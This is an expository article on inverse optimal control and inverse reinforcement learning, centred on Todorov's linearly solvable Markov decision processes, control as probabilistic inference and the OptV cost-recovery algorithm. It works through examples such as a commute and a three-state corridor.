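# Inverse optimal control with linearly solvable Markov decision processes and control as probabilistic inference

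## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of what it did. The agent, or demonstrator, may be a person, an animal or a machine. The answer is a cost function, which gives each situation and choice a number that is low for what the demonstrator seeks and high for what it avoids. Engineers named the problem, and machine-learning researchers, who came to it later, mostly call it inverse reinforcement learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) uses both names for the task of learning the hidden objectives behind demonstrated behaviour.

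To infer a demonstrator's costs from its behaviour, an observer needs a model of how costs produce behaviour. Two closely related models make this inference unusually simple. In a linearly solvable Markov decision process, the demonstrator incurs a cost whenever it makes the system move differently from how it would move if the demonstrator did nothing. Control as probabilistic inference treats the demonstrator's behaviour as the probability distribution over its actions, given that every step was a good one. Both models use a few ideas from control theory and probability, which the example of a drive home can introduce.

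### The forward problem

A woman drives home from her office every evening and wants the trip to take as little time as possible. Getting out of the car park takes 5 minutes. From there, the back streets always take 22 minutes. The motorway takes 12 minutes when it is clear, which is three evenings in four. Otherwise it jams, and she can either sit it out for 40 minutes or spend 6 minutes reaching the next exit and finish the trip through the back streets.

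A *state* x describes her situation in enough detail to base a decision on. The states here are at the office, on the clear motorway, in the jam, on the back streets and at home. An *action* a is something she can choose in a state. The *transition probability* p(x'|x,a) is the chance that state x' comes next when she takes action a in state x. If she chooses the motorway at the office, the road is clear with probability 3/4 and jammed with probability 1/4. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which makes the problem a *Markov decision process*. The *cost* ℓ(x,a) of taking action a in state x is measured here in minutes, and the *reward* r is the negative of the cost. A *policy* π(a|x) gives the probability of each action in each state.

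The *value function* v(x) is the least expected total cost from state x onwards. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

v(x) = min over a of [ ℓ(x,a) + Σ p(x'|x,a) v(x') ], with the sum running over the next states x'.

In words, the least cost from here on is the cost of the best next step plus the average least cost from wherever that step leads. Starting at home, where v = 0, one can work backwards:

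- v(clear motorway) = 12 and v(back streets) = 22
- v(jam) = min(40, 6 + 22) = 28
- v(office) = 5 + min(¾ × 12 + ¼ × 28, 22) = 5 + min(16, 22) = 21

So she should take the motorway and leave it whenever it jams. Finding the best behaviour for a given cost, as here, is the *forward problem*. Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that dynamic programming and reinforcement learning both solve the Bellman equation. Dynamic programming requires known transition probabilities and rewards, while reinforcement learning estimates values from sampled steps.

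### Why the inverse problem has too many answers

Suppose an observer knows the road map and the odds of a jam, watches the woman follow this policy, and wants to find her costs. This is the *inverse problem*, and he cannot solve it however long he watches, because different costs would lead her to drive the same way. If sitting out the jam cost her 29 minutes, or 1,000, the exit would still be the better choice at 28. If he doubles every cost, the best policy stays the same. If he adds 10 minutes to every step that leads into the back streets and subtracts 10 from the step that leads out of them, the total cost of every complete trip stays the same. If he sets all costs to zero, her policy is optimal because every policy is.

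A problem is *ill-posed* if its data do not single out one answer. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterised the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and identified the large size of that set, called degeneracy, as a key issue in every version of the problem it treated. To choose among the rewards that fit, the paper used a heuristic that prefers one under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. This turns the inverse problem into a linear programme, which computers solve quickly, but the preference is not based on anything known about the demonstrator. A driver who finds the two routes nearly equal and a driver who detests the back streets can leave identical records, and the heuristic must then assign both drivers the same costs.

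More data about optimal behaviour does not help either. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch pointed out in 2021 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward, and they credited the observation to a 1998 paper by Stuart Russell. Economists call this a question of identification, which Rawat describes as whether the data can distinguish the true model from others that would have produced the same observations.

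The candidate costs all predict the same driving only while the roads stay as they are. If the city closes the motorway exit, the driver has to sit out any jam. With a sitting cost of 40 minutes, the motorway now costs ¾ × 12 + ¼ × 40 = 19 on average, and she should still take it. With a sitting cost of 100, it costs 34, and she should switch to the back streets. The old record fits both sitting costs equally well. This ambiguity matters because much of the reason for inferring a cost, instead of copying the behaviour, is to carry it over to new conditions. Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot whose designers recovered a cost for footsteps from expert demonstrations and could then plan steps on different terrain. In cognitive science and neuroscience, researchers may study the cost itself, for instance when they ask what the brain minimises as it moves an arm.

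### Demonstrators who do not always choose the best

So far the woman has always acted optimally. Suppose instead that in twenty jams she takes the exit eighteen times and stays in the jam twice. If she always chose an optimal action, she could do both only if the two options had exactly the same cost. The observer could then infer only costs that make the options tie, including a cost of zero everywhere, and a tie doesn't explain why she takes the exit much more often than she stays.

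In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) found the same problem in earlier methods that looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour clearly outperforms the alternatives. Often no such reward exists, either because the demonstrator is imperfect or because the planner's description of the world leaves out something that mattered to the demonstrator. Their data came from the GPS records of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles. On held-out test trips, a model that always picks the fastest route reproduced at least 90 per cent of the driven route in only 43 per cent of cases.

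That figure alone does not show that the drivers made mistakes, since they may care about turns and road types as well as time. But when the team fitted weights to 22 such features, the most likely route under their best model still reached the nine-tenths mark in only 53 per cent of cases, even after they had discarded roughly 30 per cent of all trips as too short, too cyclic or too noisy. The remaining gap presumably reflects both preferences that the features missed and inconsistency in the drivers' choices, which cannot be separated using route records alone.

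The observer therefore needs a model that gives every available choice some probability and gives better choices more. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every algorithm needs some behavioural model, and that the true relation between human preferences and behaviour is very complex. This means that any formula simple enough to invert will be an idealisation.

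### Entropy, divergence and the soft maximum

The formulas that researchers actually use are built from three quantities, all of them with natural logarithms.

*Entropy*, H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i), measures how spread out a probability distribution p is. It is log 2, or about 0.69, for two outcomes with probability 1/2 each. It falls to about 0.56 for probabilities 3/4 and 1/4, and to zero when one outcome is certain.

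The *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution π departs from a reference distribution p: KL(π‖p) = Σ π(i) log [π(i)/p(i)]. If p is (1/2, 1/2) and π is (3/4, 1/4), the divergence is ¾ log 1.5 + ¼ log 0.5, about 0.13. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.14, so the divergence is not symmetric. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and infinite if π gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under p.

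*Log-sum-exp* combines several numbers by exponentiating them, adding the results, and taking the logarithm. For rewards of 1 and 3 it gives log(e¹ + e³), about 3.13, which is slightly more than the larger reward. For 10 and 30 it exceeds 30 by only about two billionths. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) therefore treats it as a soft maximum that approaches the hard maximum as the numbers grow. For costs, flipping the signs gives a soft minimum, which for costs of 1 and 3 is −log(e⁻¹ + e⁻³), about 0.87.

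Much of the mathematics of noisy choice depends on a connection between log-sum-exp and entropy. Suppose someone choosing between rewards of 1 and 3 wants to maximise the average reward plus the entropy of the choice. The best policy picks each option with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward, so it picks the better option about 88 per cent of the time. The average reward is then 2.76 and the entropy is 0.37. Their sum is 3.13, which is the log-sum-exp of the two rewards and the highest total any policy can achieve. If a penalty on KL divergence from some reference behaviour replaces the entropy term, the same argument gives choice probabilities proportional to the exponentiated rewards weighted by the reference probabilities.

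The best-known model of imperfect choice in this field applies exponentiated reward to whole trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues describe a trajectory ζ by feature counts f(ζ), such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and take its total reward, or return, to be a weighted sum θ·f(ζ). They then ask for a distribution over trajectories whose average feature counts match the observed ones. Many distributions do, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, on the principle that it expresses no preference beyond what the match requires. In a world without chance, the result is

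P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f(ζ)) over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories with equal return are equally likely, and a higher return makes a trajectory exponentially more likely.

In the jam, where neither option involves any further chance, this model can use the exceptions that strict optimality could not explain. Odds of eighteen to two mean that the two returns differ by log 9, or about 2.2. If the woman had always left, the observer could have inferred only that she preferred leaving to sitting it out. Because she sometimes stayed, he can also estimate how strong that preference is, in the model's units. The estimate is valid only if the formula describes how she chooses. If she stayed twice because she was on the telephone and missed the exit, the figure of 2.2 reflects her attention as well as her dislike of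 waiting.

### From Kalman to control as inference

The inverse question was posed before anyone tried to answer it with behavioural data. In a research memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy under the constraints of a control problem, and solved some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman studied inverse optimality in connection with the stability of control systems, and later authors usually cite his paper as the starting point.

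Kalman's idea later inspired a design method, which Dvijotham and Todorov (2010) summarise in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*. The engineer guesses a function that could serve as a value function, derives the corresponding control law, and then computes the cost for which that law is optimal. Apart from the guessing, this is easier than the forward problem, because for many systems an explicit formula gives the cost from the value function.

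The next step came from work on the forward problem. For a system that moves continuously under random disturbance, the counterpart of the Bellman equation is a nonlinear partial differential equation, which is hard to solve. Bert Kappen showed in 2005 that for some of these systems the equation becomes linear once one exponentiates the negative value function. Noise and control must act on the system through the same channels, and the control cost must be tied to the strength of the noise. The solution is an average over the random paths the system would take without control, so the method is called path integral control. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) gave the counterpart for discrete states. Its control cost is the KL divergence between controlled and uncontrolled transition probabilities, and its Bellman equation also becomes linear.

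Ziebart's maximum entropy method, published in 2008, came out of research on imitation and did not state the forward control problem it was inverting. In 2010 Dvijotham and Todorov showed that this problem was a special case of Todorov's linearly solvable Markov decision process, and they published inverse algorithms for the general case. The fastest of these fits the value function to the data, then uses a formula to compute the cost from it. Engineers studying stability had already computed costs from value functions this way, but without data.

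Meanwhile, several groups had been treating control as probabilistic inference, under names such as Kalman duality and KL-divergence control. In a 2018 tutorial, Levine unified these approaches using a binary variable at each time step that indicates whether the step is optimal. He argued that they shared the same basic framework, although their derivations differed.

Inferring costs from behaviour is generally ill-posed, as discussed above, but the 2010 paper shows that in Todorov's class of problems the policy determines the value function and the cost uniquely. This result assumes that the demonstrator trades state costs against KL divergence from uncontrolled behaviour at a fixed rate, and that the observer already knows what the uncontrolled behaviour is. An observer who applies the algorithm to a commuter, a taxi driver or a reaching arm will get a single cost whether or not these assumptions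 hold.

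## Markov decision problems whose Bellman equation is linear

The Bellman equation for the drive home contains a minimum over actions. Solving it requires comparing the actions in every state. The best action depends on values that are still unknown, so a large problem usually needs many rounds of comparison. Todorov's class of problems removes the minimum by changing what counts as an action.

### Choosing probabilities and paying for the change

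In an ordinary Markov decision process, "take the exit" affects what happens next only through its transition probabilities. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, therefore drops the list of actions. The controller, meaning whoever or whatever makes the decisions, chooses the transition probabilities directly. Let p(x'|x) be the *passive dynamics*, the probabilities that hold when nobody exerts any control, and let u(x'|x) be the probabilities the controller puts in their place. One step then costs

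ℓ(x,u) = q(x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x) ).

The *state cost* q(x) is the part of the cost of a step in state x that does not depend on the control, and it can be any function. The second term is the *KL control cost*. It is zero if the controller does not change the passive dynamics and infinite if u allows a transition that is impossible under p, so the controller cannot jump to a distant goal. A problem with this cost is a *linearly solvable Markov decision process*, or LMDP.

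Todorov's 2006 paper interprets the control cost, a KL divergence, as an expected payment. Before each step, the controller sets a price log[u(x'|x)/p(x'|x)] for every possible next state, then pays the price of the state that occurs. The price is positive for states the controller has made more likely and negative for states it has made less likely.

A coin toss from the 2009 paper shows the trade-off. The coin is fair under the passive dynamics, and the state cost is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Leaving the coin fair gives an average total cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time avoids the state cost but has a control cost of log 2, about 0.69. The best bias gives heads a probability of 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38. Optimal behaviour in an LMDP is generally random because removing the remaining randomness would increase the control cost by more than it reduced the state cost.

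### Where the minimum disappears

Putting the LMDP cost into the Bellman equation gives

v(x) = min over u of [ q(x) + Σ u(x'|x) log( u(x'|x) / p(x'|x) ) + Σ u(x'|x) v(x') ].

Both sums are averages under u, so one can merge them. To do this, define the *desirability* of a state as z(x) = exp(−v(x)), which is large where the remaining cost is small. Since v(x') = −log z(x'), the two sums together equal

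Σ u(x'|x) log( u(x'|x) / [p(x'|x) z(x')] ).

This would be a KL divergence if the products p(x'|x)z(x') added up to one. They add up to

G[z](x) = Σ p(x'|x) z(x'),

which is the expected desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. Dividing the products by G[z](x) turns them into a probability distribution, and compensating for the division produces an extra term, −log G[z](x). The Bellman equation becomes

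v(x) = min over u of [ q(x) − log G[z](x) + KL( u(·|x) ‖ p(·|x)z(·)/G[z](x) ) ].

The minimum disappears here. Only the KL divergence depends on u, and it falls to its minimum of zero when its two distributions are equal. The optimal law is therefore

u*(x'|x) = p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x),

which leaves v(x) = q(x) − log G[z](x). Changing signs and exponentiating gives

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of desirabilities with known weights, so the equation is linear in z, though not in the costs, which enter through an exponential.

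Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, reduce the derivation to one identity: the minimum over u of the sum of KL(u‖p) and the average of v under u equals −log of the average of exp(−v) under p. The resulting value is the soft minimum from the previous section, weighted by the passive probabilities. They add that other researchers had already used the identity to characterise Bayesian posteriors, a connection that control as inference builds on.

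### A corridor with three states

Suppose a corridor has two states, A and B, and a goal G. Under the passive dynamics the system moves from A to A or B, and from B to A or G, each with probability 1/2. A step in A or B costs log 2, so exp(−q) = 1/2 there. Reaching G costs nothing and ends the task, so z(G) = 1. The linear equations are:

- z(A) = ½ × [½ z(A) + ½ z(B)], which gives z(B) = 3z(A)
- z(B) = ½ × [½ z(A) + ½]

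Substituting the first into the second gives z(A) = 1/11 and z(B) = 3/11. The optimal law weights each passive probability by the desirability of the next state:

- from A, the system moves to B with probability (3/11) / (1/11 + 3/11) = 3/4
- from B, it moves to G with probability 1 / (1/11 + 1) = 11/12

The least expected cost from A is v(A) = log 11, about 2.40. Under the passive dynamics, the system takes six steps on average to get from A to G, which costs 6 log 2, or about 4.16. Forcing it along A, B, G costs log 2 per step for the state and another log 2 per step for control, about 2.77 in total. The optimal law has a lower expected cost than either. It takes about 2.5 steps on average and allows an occasional step back.

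For larger problems, a standard solver can handle the linear system. Policy iteration, a classical method for ordinary Markov decision processes, solves a linear system of the same size to evaluate each policy, then improves the policy and repeats. Todorov therefore counts solving an LMDP completely as half a step of policy iteration.

Another method starts with z = 1 everywhere and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equation. In the corridor, z(A) goes through 0.5, 0.25, 0.156, 0.117 and 0.102 as it converges to 1/11, or about 0.091. The 2006 paper shows that this *z iteration* converges to the unique solution if the state costs are nonnegative and the system can reach a cost-free terminal state from every state. Larger state costs make it converge faster.

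### Average and discounted costs

The corridor is a *first-exit* problem, in which costs accumulate until the system enters a terminal state. The desirability z of a terminal state is exp(−final cost). If the task instead lasts a fixed number of steps, z also depends on time, and we compute it backwards from the last step, using z at each step to find z at the step before.

Some tasks never end, and the controller then minimises the average cost per step, c. Todorov's supplementary notes to *Efficient computation of optimal actions* give the equation for this case:

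exp(−c) z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z](x).

Here −log z(x) measures how much higher or lower the cost is when starting in x than in other states. If M is the matrix with entries exp(−q(x))p(x'|x), the equation becomes Mz = exp(−c)z, so z is an eigenvector of M. The solution is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and c is minus the logarithm of that eigenvalue.

In a small example, a system without control enters either of two states with probability 1/2 at every step. One state has cost 0 and the other has cost log 2. The rows of M are (1/2, 1/2) and (1/4, 1/4), its largest eigenvalue is 3/4, and the corresponding eigenvector is (2, 1). The optimal controller therefore makes the zero-cost state twice as likely as the other, and the average cost is log(4/3), about 0.29, compared with 0.35 without control.

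In reinforcement learning, researchers often use *discounted* costs, in which a cost one step later counts only α times as much, with α below 1. The minimum still disappears in the same way, with αv(x') in place of v(x'). But exp(−αv) equals z raised to the power α, so the equation becomes

z(x) = exp(−q(x)) G[z^α](x).

Doubling z now multiplies the right-hand side by 2^α instead of 2, so the equation is no longer linear. Todorov observed in 2006 that the iteration still converges rapidly, but linear solvers and eigenvector methods don't apply. Dvijotham and Todorov therefore leave discounted problems out of their overview.

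### The probability of a whole trajectory

The linear equation says that G[z](x) = exp(q(x)) z(x). Substituting this into the optimal law gives

u*(x'|x) = exp(−q(x)) p(x'|x) z(x') / z(x).

To find the probability of a trajectory x₀, x₁, …, x_T that ends in a terminal state, multiply these terms along the way. Each intermediate desirability appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. At the end, z(x_T) = exp(−q(x_T)). The result is

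P*(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) = p(x₁, …, x_T | x₀) × exp(−[q(x₀) + … + q(x_T)]) / z(x₀).

Under optimal control, the probability of a trajectory is its passive probability times exp(−total state cost), divided by the desirability of the starting state. The direct route A, B, G has passive probability 1/4 and state cost 2 log 2, so its optimal probability is 1/4 × 1/4 × 11 = 11/16. Multiplying the step probabilities found earlier, 3/4 and 11/12, gives the same result. A route with one wait in A has probability 1/8 × 1/8 × 11 = 11/64.

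The most likely trajectory minimises the sum of q(x) − log p(x'|x) over its steps. This is a deterministic shortest-path problem, so Todorov points out that efficient methods for such problems can find the most likely behaviour of a stochastic system.

### Solving for z by averaging over random paths

Since the trajectory probabilities must add up to one, the formula also gives an expression for z itself:

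z(x₀) = average, under the passive dynamics, of exp(−total state cost).

In the corridor, each path of n steps from A to G contributes (¼)ⁿ. There is one path of two steps, one of three, two of four, three of five, and so on, so the total is 1/16 + 1/64 + 2/256 + 3/1024 + … = 1/11. In continuous time, the same average is the path integral that gave Kappen's method its name. Because every route adds to z, states with several good routes to the goal have lower costs than equally distant states with only one.

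In *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, Kappen interprets the average in terms of particles that move without control and disappear at a rate set by the state cost. In the corridor, a particle would survive each step in A or B with probability exp(−q) = 1/2. The desirability of A is then the probability that a particle starting there reaches the goal, which is 1/11.

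One can therefore estimate z by simulating the uncontrolled system many times and averaging, without solving any equation. However, low-cost paths may be very rare under the passive dynamics. Kappen tested this in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* on a particle that drifts at random and has to pass through one of two openings in a wall. Most simulated particles hit the wall, and even with 100,000 of them the estimated cost was off by up to about 6 for some starting points. He then steered the particles along the best noise-free routes and reweighted the results to correct for the steering, which is called importance sampling. With only 100 particles per starting point, the largest error was about 0.1. Reweighting needs a model of the passive dynamics, so observing the uncontrolled system is no longer enough.

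### Combining the solutions of several tasks

Linear equations have the useful property that a weighted sum of solutions is again a solution. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, applies this to tasks that share passive dynamics, state costs and terminal states, and differ only in their final costs f₁, f₂ and so on. If a new task has a final cost f with

exp(−f(x)) = w₁ exp(−f₁(x)) + w₂ exp(−f₂(x)) + …

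at every terminal state, its desirability is w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … everywhere. Its optimal law is a mixture of the old ones, in which law k has the weight w_k z_k(x) divided by the sum of all such terms. The weights depend on the state, so each old law counts for more where its own task is going well.

Suppose the corridor has an exit at each end, so that A leads passively to a left exit or to B, and B leads to A or to a right exit, again with equal probabilities and state costs of log 2. If only the left exit is allowed, the desirabilities of A and B are 4/15 and 1/15. If only the right exit is allowed, they are 1/15 and 4/15. If either exit is allowed, the two solutions add, giving 1/3 for both states. At A, the control law for the left exit has weight 4/5 and a 15/16 probability of exiting left on the next step, while the law for the right exit has zero probability of doing so. The mixture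 therefore exits left on the next step with probability 4/5 × 15/16 = 3/4, the same answer as solving the combined task directly.

Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that when the rewards of two ordinary Markov decision processes are added, there is in general no simple way to get the new value function from the two old ones. LMDPs do not solve that problem either, because their exponentiated final costs are added, not the costs themselves. The new final cost is a soft minimum of the old ones, so blending LMDP solutions suits tasks of the form "reach this place or that one". Saxe and colleagues blended solutions for reaching single points to make a simulated two-joint arm reach any point in a rectangle.

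Todorov also applied the method to a model of human arm movements with about 20 million states. Solving for one target took about 30 iterations and less than two minutes. He then mixed the control laws for two targets to get a controller that moves the hand toward one or the other depending on where the hand starts, and can switch targets if something pushes the hand on the way. He described these results as preliminary.

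### Continuous motion

For the continuous systems that Kappen studied, the state changes, in Todorov's notation, according to

dx = a(x) dt + B(x)(u dt + σ dω).

Here a(x) is the drift without control, u is now a vector of control signals such as forces, B(x) determines how these signals move the state, and σ dω is random noise of strength σ. Control theorists call this a control-affine diffusion, because the control enters linearly while a(x) and B(x) can be any functions of the state. The cost per unit of time is

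q(x) + ‖u‖² / (2σ²),

which is the state cost plus the squared size of the control divided by twice the noise variance.

This control cost is equivalent to the KL cost. Over a short time h, the uncontrolled system moves to a point drawn from a Gaussian distribution. Control shifts the mean of that distribution and leaves its variance unchanged. In one dimension with B = 1, the shift is hu and the variance is hσ². The KL divergence between two Gaussians with equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which is hu²/(2σ²), exactly the control cost over time h. Dvijotham and Todorov note that letting the controller choose any distribution for the next state does not change the optimal law as h goes to zero.

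One dimension with B = 1 is enough to show how Kappen's equation becomes linear. The best control is then u = −σ²v', where v' is the slope of the value function. With this control the equation is

0 = q + av' − ½σ²(v')² + ½σ²v''.

The squared slope makes it nonlinear. Now substitute v = −log z, so that v' = −z'/z and v'' = −z''/z + (z'/z)². The squared term from v'' cancels the squared slope, and the equation reduces to

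qz = az' + ½σ²z''.

According to Kappen, this logarithmic substitution goes back to Schrödinger, and W. Fleming first used it in control theory in 1978.

One of the squared terms comes from the control cost and the other from the noise, and they cancel only because the coefficients of the noise and the control cost match. In several dimensions, Kappen shows that they cancel only if the noise covariance is proportional to BR⁻¹Bᵀ, where R is the matrix of weights in the quadratic control cost. Control then has a lower cost in directions with more noise and is impossible in directions without noise. For a body moved by forces, the noise must act on its velocity and cannot act directly on its position.

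This requirement excludes real problems. For example, the model does not cover a car in a crosswind if the driver can only brake and accelerate, because neither action can push the car sideways. Todorov considers this a more serious limitation than the KL form of the control cost.

Noise can also change which behaviour is best. In one of Kappen's examples, a particle must pass through one of two narrow slits, one unit to either side of the centre. Without noise, the best control steers towards the nearer slit from the start. With noise of variance ν, it steers towards the middle until the remaining time falls below 1/ν, and only then aims for one slit. Waiting can save control effort, since random motion may carry the particle towards either slit.

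Researchers still use the linear equation to plan robot motion. In *Neural Navigation Functions for Zero-Shot Generalizable Motion Planning*, Shaffer, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict local coefficients of a desirability equation from the shape of a floor plan, and solved the equation to guide a simulated robot. They report that this method performed up to five times better on unfamiliar layouts than networks that predict the value function directly.

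### Tests and approximations in Todorov's 2009 paper

The 2009 paper tested how much time the linear equation saves. One task was to park a car on a hill as quickly and with as little effort as possible, with position and speed divided into a 101 by 101 grid of states. Z iteration found an equally good control law about 10 times faster than policy iteration and 100 times faster than value iteration, another classical method. The comparison counted updates and left out the work the two older methods do to compute minima, so if anything it understates the difference.

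Todorov's second test compared two ways of learning from experience, *Z-learning* and Q-learning. After each observed move from x to x', Z-learning shifts its estimate of z(x) a little towards exp(−q(x)) z(x'). It can learn the optimal values while the system moves passively, without a model of the passive dynamics. Q-learning, a standard method, has to learn a separate value for every action in every state. On a grid with obstacles, Z-learning approached the correct values faster, after Todorov had tuned the learning rates of both methods by hand. In a similar comparison in the 2006 paper, the two methods did equally well on a small grid and Z-learning was faster on a larger one.

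Todorov also tested LMDPs as a way to approximate shortest paths in a network. He let the passive dynamics be a random walk along the network's links and gave every node except the destination the same large state cost ρ. Control costs per step are bounded, so as ρ grows, the value function divided by ρ approaches the length of the shortest path. On a map of 190,914 internet routers with 609,066 links, the method with ρ = 40 was about five times faster than dynamic programming, and rounding its answers down gave the correct length for every router. If ρ is too large, however, exp(−ρ) becomes so small that a computer rounds some desirabilities to zero. He left a thorough comparison with specialised shortest-path algorithms for later.

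To approximate an ordinary Markov decision process with a list of actions by an LMDP, one finds a state cost and passive dynamics for each state under which every action on the list has its original cost. This requires solving a small system of linear equations per state. After solving the LMDP, one replaces each optimal distribution with the most similar action from the list. Todorov tested this on a problem in which the owner of a machine with 100 levels of wear decides in each of 50 periods how much to spend on repairs. The resulting policy cost 0.9 per cent more than the best one, while a random policy cost 64 per cent more. He had no theoretical bound on the error.

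The passive dynamics in this construction are a mathematical device and need not describe what the machine does when nobody repairs it. Computing them requires knowing the cost of every action, so an observer trying to infer those costs from behaviour cannot use this method.

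## Recovering costs by fitting the value function

Given the passive dynamics and the value function of an LMDP, one can compute the optimal control law and the state cost without solving the control problem. Dvijotham and Todorov based their main inverse algorithm, OptV, on this fact. It fits the value function to observed transitions and then computes the state cost from it.

Most earlier inverse methods start by guessing a cost, then solve the forward problem for it, compare the result with the demonstrator's behaviour, adjust the guess and repeat. Dvijotham and Todorov objected that this requires a good forward solver, and that people often turn to demonstrations because they lack one. They cite Pieter Abbeel and colleagues, who tried their own inverse method on aerobatic helicopter flight, gave up on it, and recorded reference trajectories from human pilots instead.

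### From transitions to a convex function

OptV uses maximum likelihood, which means that it looks for the value function under which the observed transitions are most probable. The data are N transitions, each from a state xₙ to a next state x'ₙ. They need not form complete trajectories. Under the optimal law, a transition has probability p(x'|x) z(x') / G[z](x). Taking negative logarithms and adding them up gives

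L = Σ [ v(x'ₙ) + log G[z](xₙ) ],

where the sum leaves out log p(x'ₙ|xₙ) because it does not depend on v. The first term involves only the state where a transition ends, and the second only the state where it starts. If a(x') is the number of arrivals in x' and b(x) the number of departures from x, then

L(v) = Σ a(x') v(x') + Σ b(x) log Σ p(x'|x) exp(−v(x')).

The observer therefore needs only the number of arrivals and departures at each state, not which departure led to which arrival. Once the observer has these counts, the work of evaluating L does not grow with the number of observations.

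This function is convex in v, so any local minimum is also a global one. The first sum is linear. Each logarithm in the second is a log-sum-exp, whose curvature along any direction equals the variance of the change in v over the possible next states, which cannot be negative.

The same likelihood is not convex as a function of z, because it contains logarithms of sums of z with a positive sign, which are concave. Dvijotham and Todorov tried minimising over z and found it slower and prone to local minima. When each state has its own parameter, v and z correspond one to one, so switching between them cannot create a true local minimum. The problem presumably came from flat regions where the minimiser stalled, or from restrictions on the form of z.

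At the minimum, all derivatives of L are zero. For each state y, this means

a(y) = Σ b(x) u*(y|x),

so the fitted law predicts exactly as many arrivals in y as the observer counted. Dvijotham and Todorov find the minimum with Newton's method, which uses the slopes and curvatures of L to fit a quadratic function at the current guess and jumps to its lowest point. If the jump goes too far, a line search shortens it.

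The last step is to read off the cost. In a first-exit problem, the linear Bellman equation gives

q(x) = log G[z](x) − log z(x).

For other types of problem, the fit is the same and only this formula changes. For average-cost problems, the right-hand side gains the average cost per step, which the observer cannot infer from the transitions, so q is known only up to a constant. With a discount factor α, behaviour depends on αv, so one divides the fitted function by α before computing the cost. Here too, adding a constant to v shifts all state costs equally, but neither constant affects behaviour.

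If there are too many states for a table, the observer can write v as a weighted sum of given features, and L is still convex in the weights. Features of the value function are harder to design than features of the cost. An engineer may know that a robot should avoid stairs without knowing how the remaining cost varies across a building. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that earlier methods need both kinds of features, because they have to approximate values or policies whenever they solve a large forward problem. If the observer wants a cost in terms of particular features, Dvijotham and Todorov suggest fitting v first and then using linear regression to fit those features to the resulting q.

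### Inverting the corridor

Consider again the corridor with states A and B and goal G. An observer has seen 12 departures from A, nine to B and three back to A, and 12 departures from B, 11 to G and one to A. The arrivals are four in A, nine in B and 11 in G. Reaching the goal costs nothing, so v(G) = 0, and

L = 4v(A) + 9v(B) + 12 log[½ exp(−v(A)) + ½ exp(−v(B))] + 12 log[½ exp(−v(A)) + ½].

Matching predicted to observed arrivals gives the solution:

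- for B, 12 z(B) / (z(A) + z(B)) = 9, so z(B) = 3z(A)
- for A, 12 z(A) / (z(A) + z(B)) + 12 z(A) / (z(A) + 1) = 4. The first term is 3, so the second is 1 and z(A) = 1/11

The fitted desirabilities are thus 1/11 and 3/11, as in the forward solution. Starting from v = 0 everywhere, Newton's method estimates v(A) as 1.67, 2.23, 2.39 and 2.40 in its first four steps. The fourth estimate matches log 11 to two decimals.

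For the costs, the observer needs the expected desirability of the next state under the passive dynamics. From A it is ½(1/11 + 3/11) = 2/11, and from B it is ½(1/11 + 1) = 6/11. So

- q(A) = log(2/11) − log(1/11) = log 2
- q(B) = log(6/11) − log(3/11) = log 2

These are the costs that produced the behaviour. The recovery is exact because the observed frequencies equal the optimal probabilities, which would seldom happen in a real sample of this size. If the demonstrator went from B back to A k times out of 12, with everything else unchanged, the same calculation would give q(B) = log(2/k). The estimated cost of B is then zero with two returns and negative with three. With no returns, L keeps falling as v(A) grows, so there is no finite estimate. The true chance of a return is 1/12, so about 35 per cent of samples of 12 departures contain none, and about 26 per cent contain two or more.

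An estimate that is easy to compute can therefore still be inaccurate. The transitions that carry the most information about B are rare, because a good controller avoids them. Larger samples help, and so do features that share information between states, although using such features means assuming that v has a particular form.

### Fitting the cost directly

Dvijotham and Todorov also derived OptQ, which treats the state costs themselves as the unknowns. For a first-exit problem one can solve the linear Bellman equation for z in terms of q and put the result into the likelihood. In the corridor this gives

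z(A) = exp(−q(A) − q(B)) / [4 − 2 exp(−q(A)) − exp(−q(A) − q(B))].

In larger problems the formula involves inverting a matrix with a row for every nonterminal state.

If the transitions come from complete trajectories, the likelihood has a simpler form. By the trajectory formula of the previous section, each trajectory contributes the logarithm of the desirability of its starting state plus the sum of its state costs. The corridor data could come from 11 trips to G, eight starting in A and three in B. Then

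L(q) = 8 log z(A) + 3 log z(B) + 12q(A) + 12q(B).

This is also convex. The desirability of a state can be written as a sum over paths, as in the previous section, so its logarithm is a log-sum-exp of linear functions of q. The proof in the paper's appendix assumes that every state has some chance, under the passive dynamics, of ending the task on the next step. State A in the corridor has no such chance, but the sum over paths still converges there and the argument holds.

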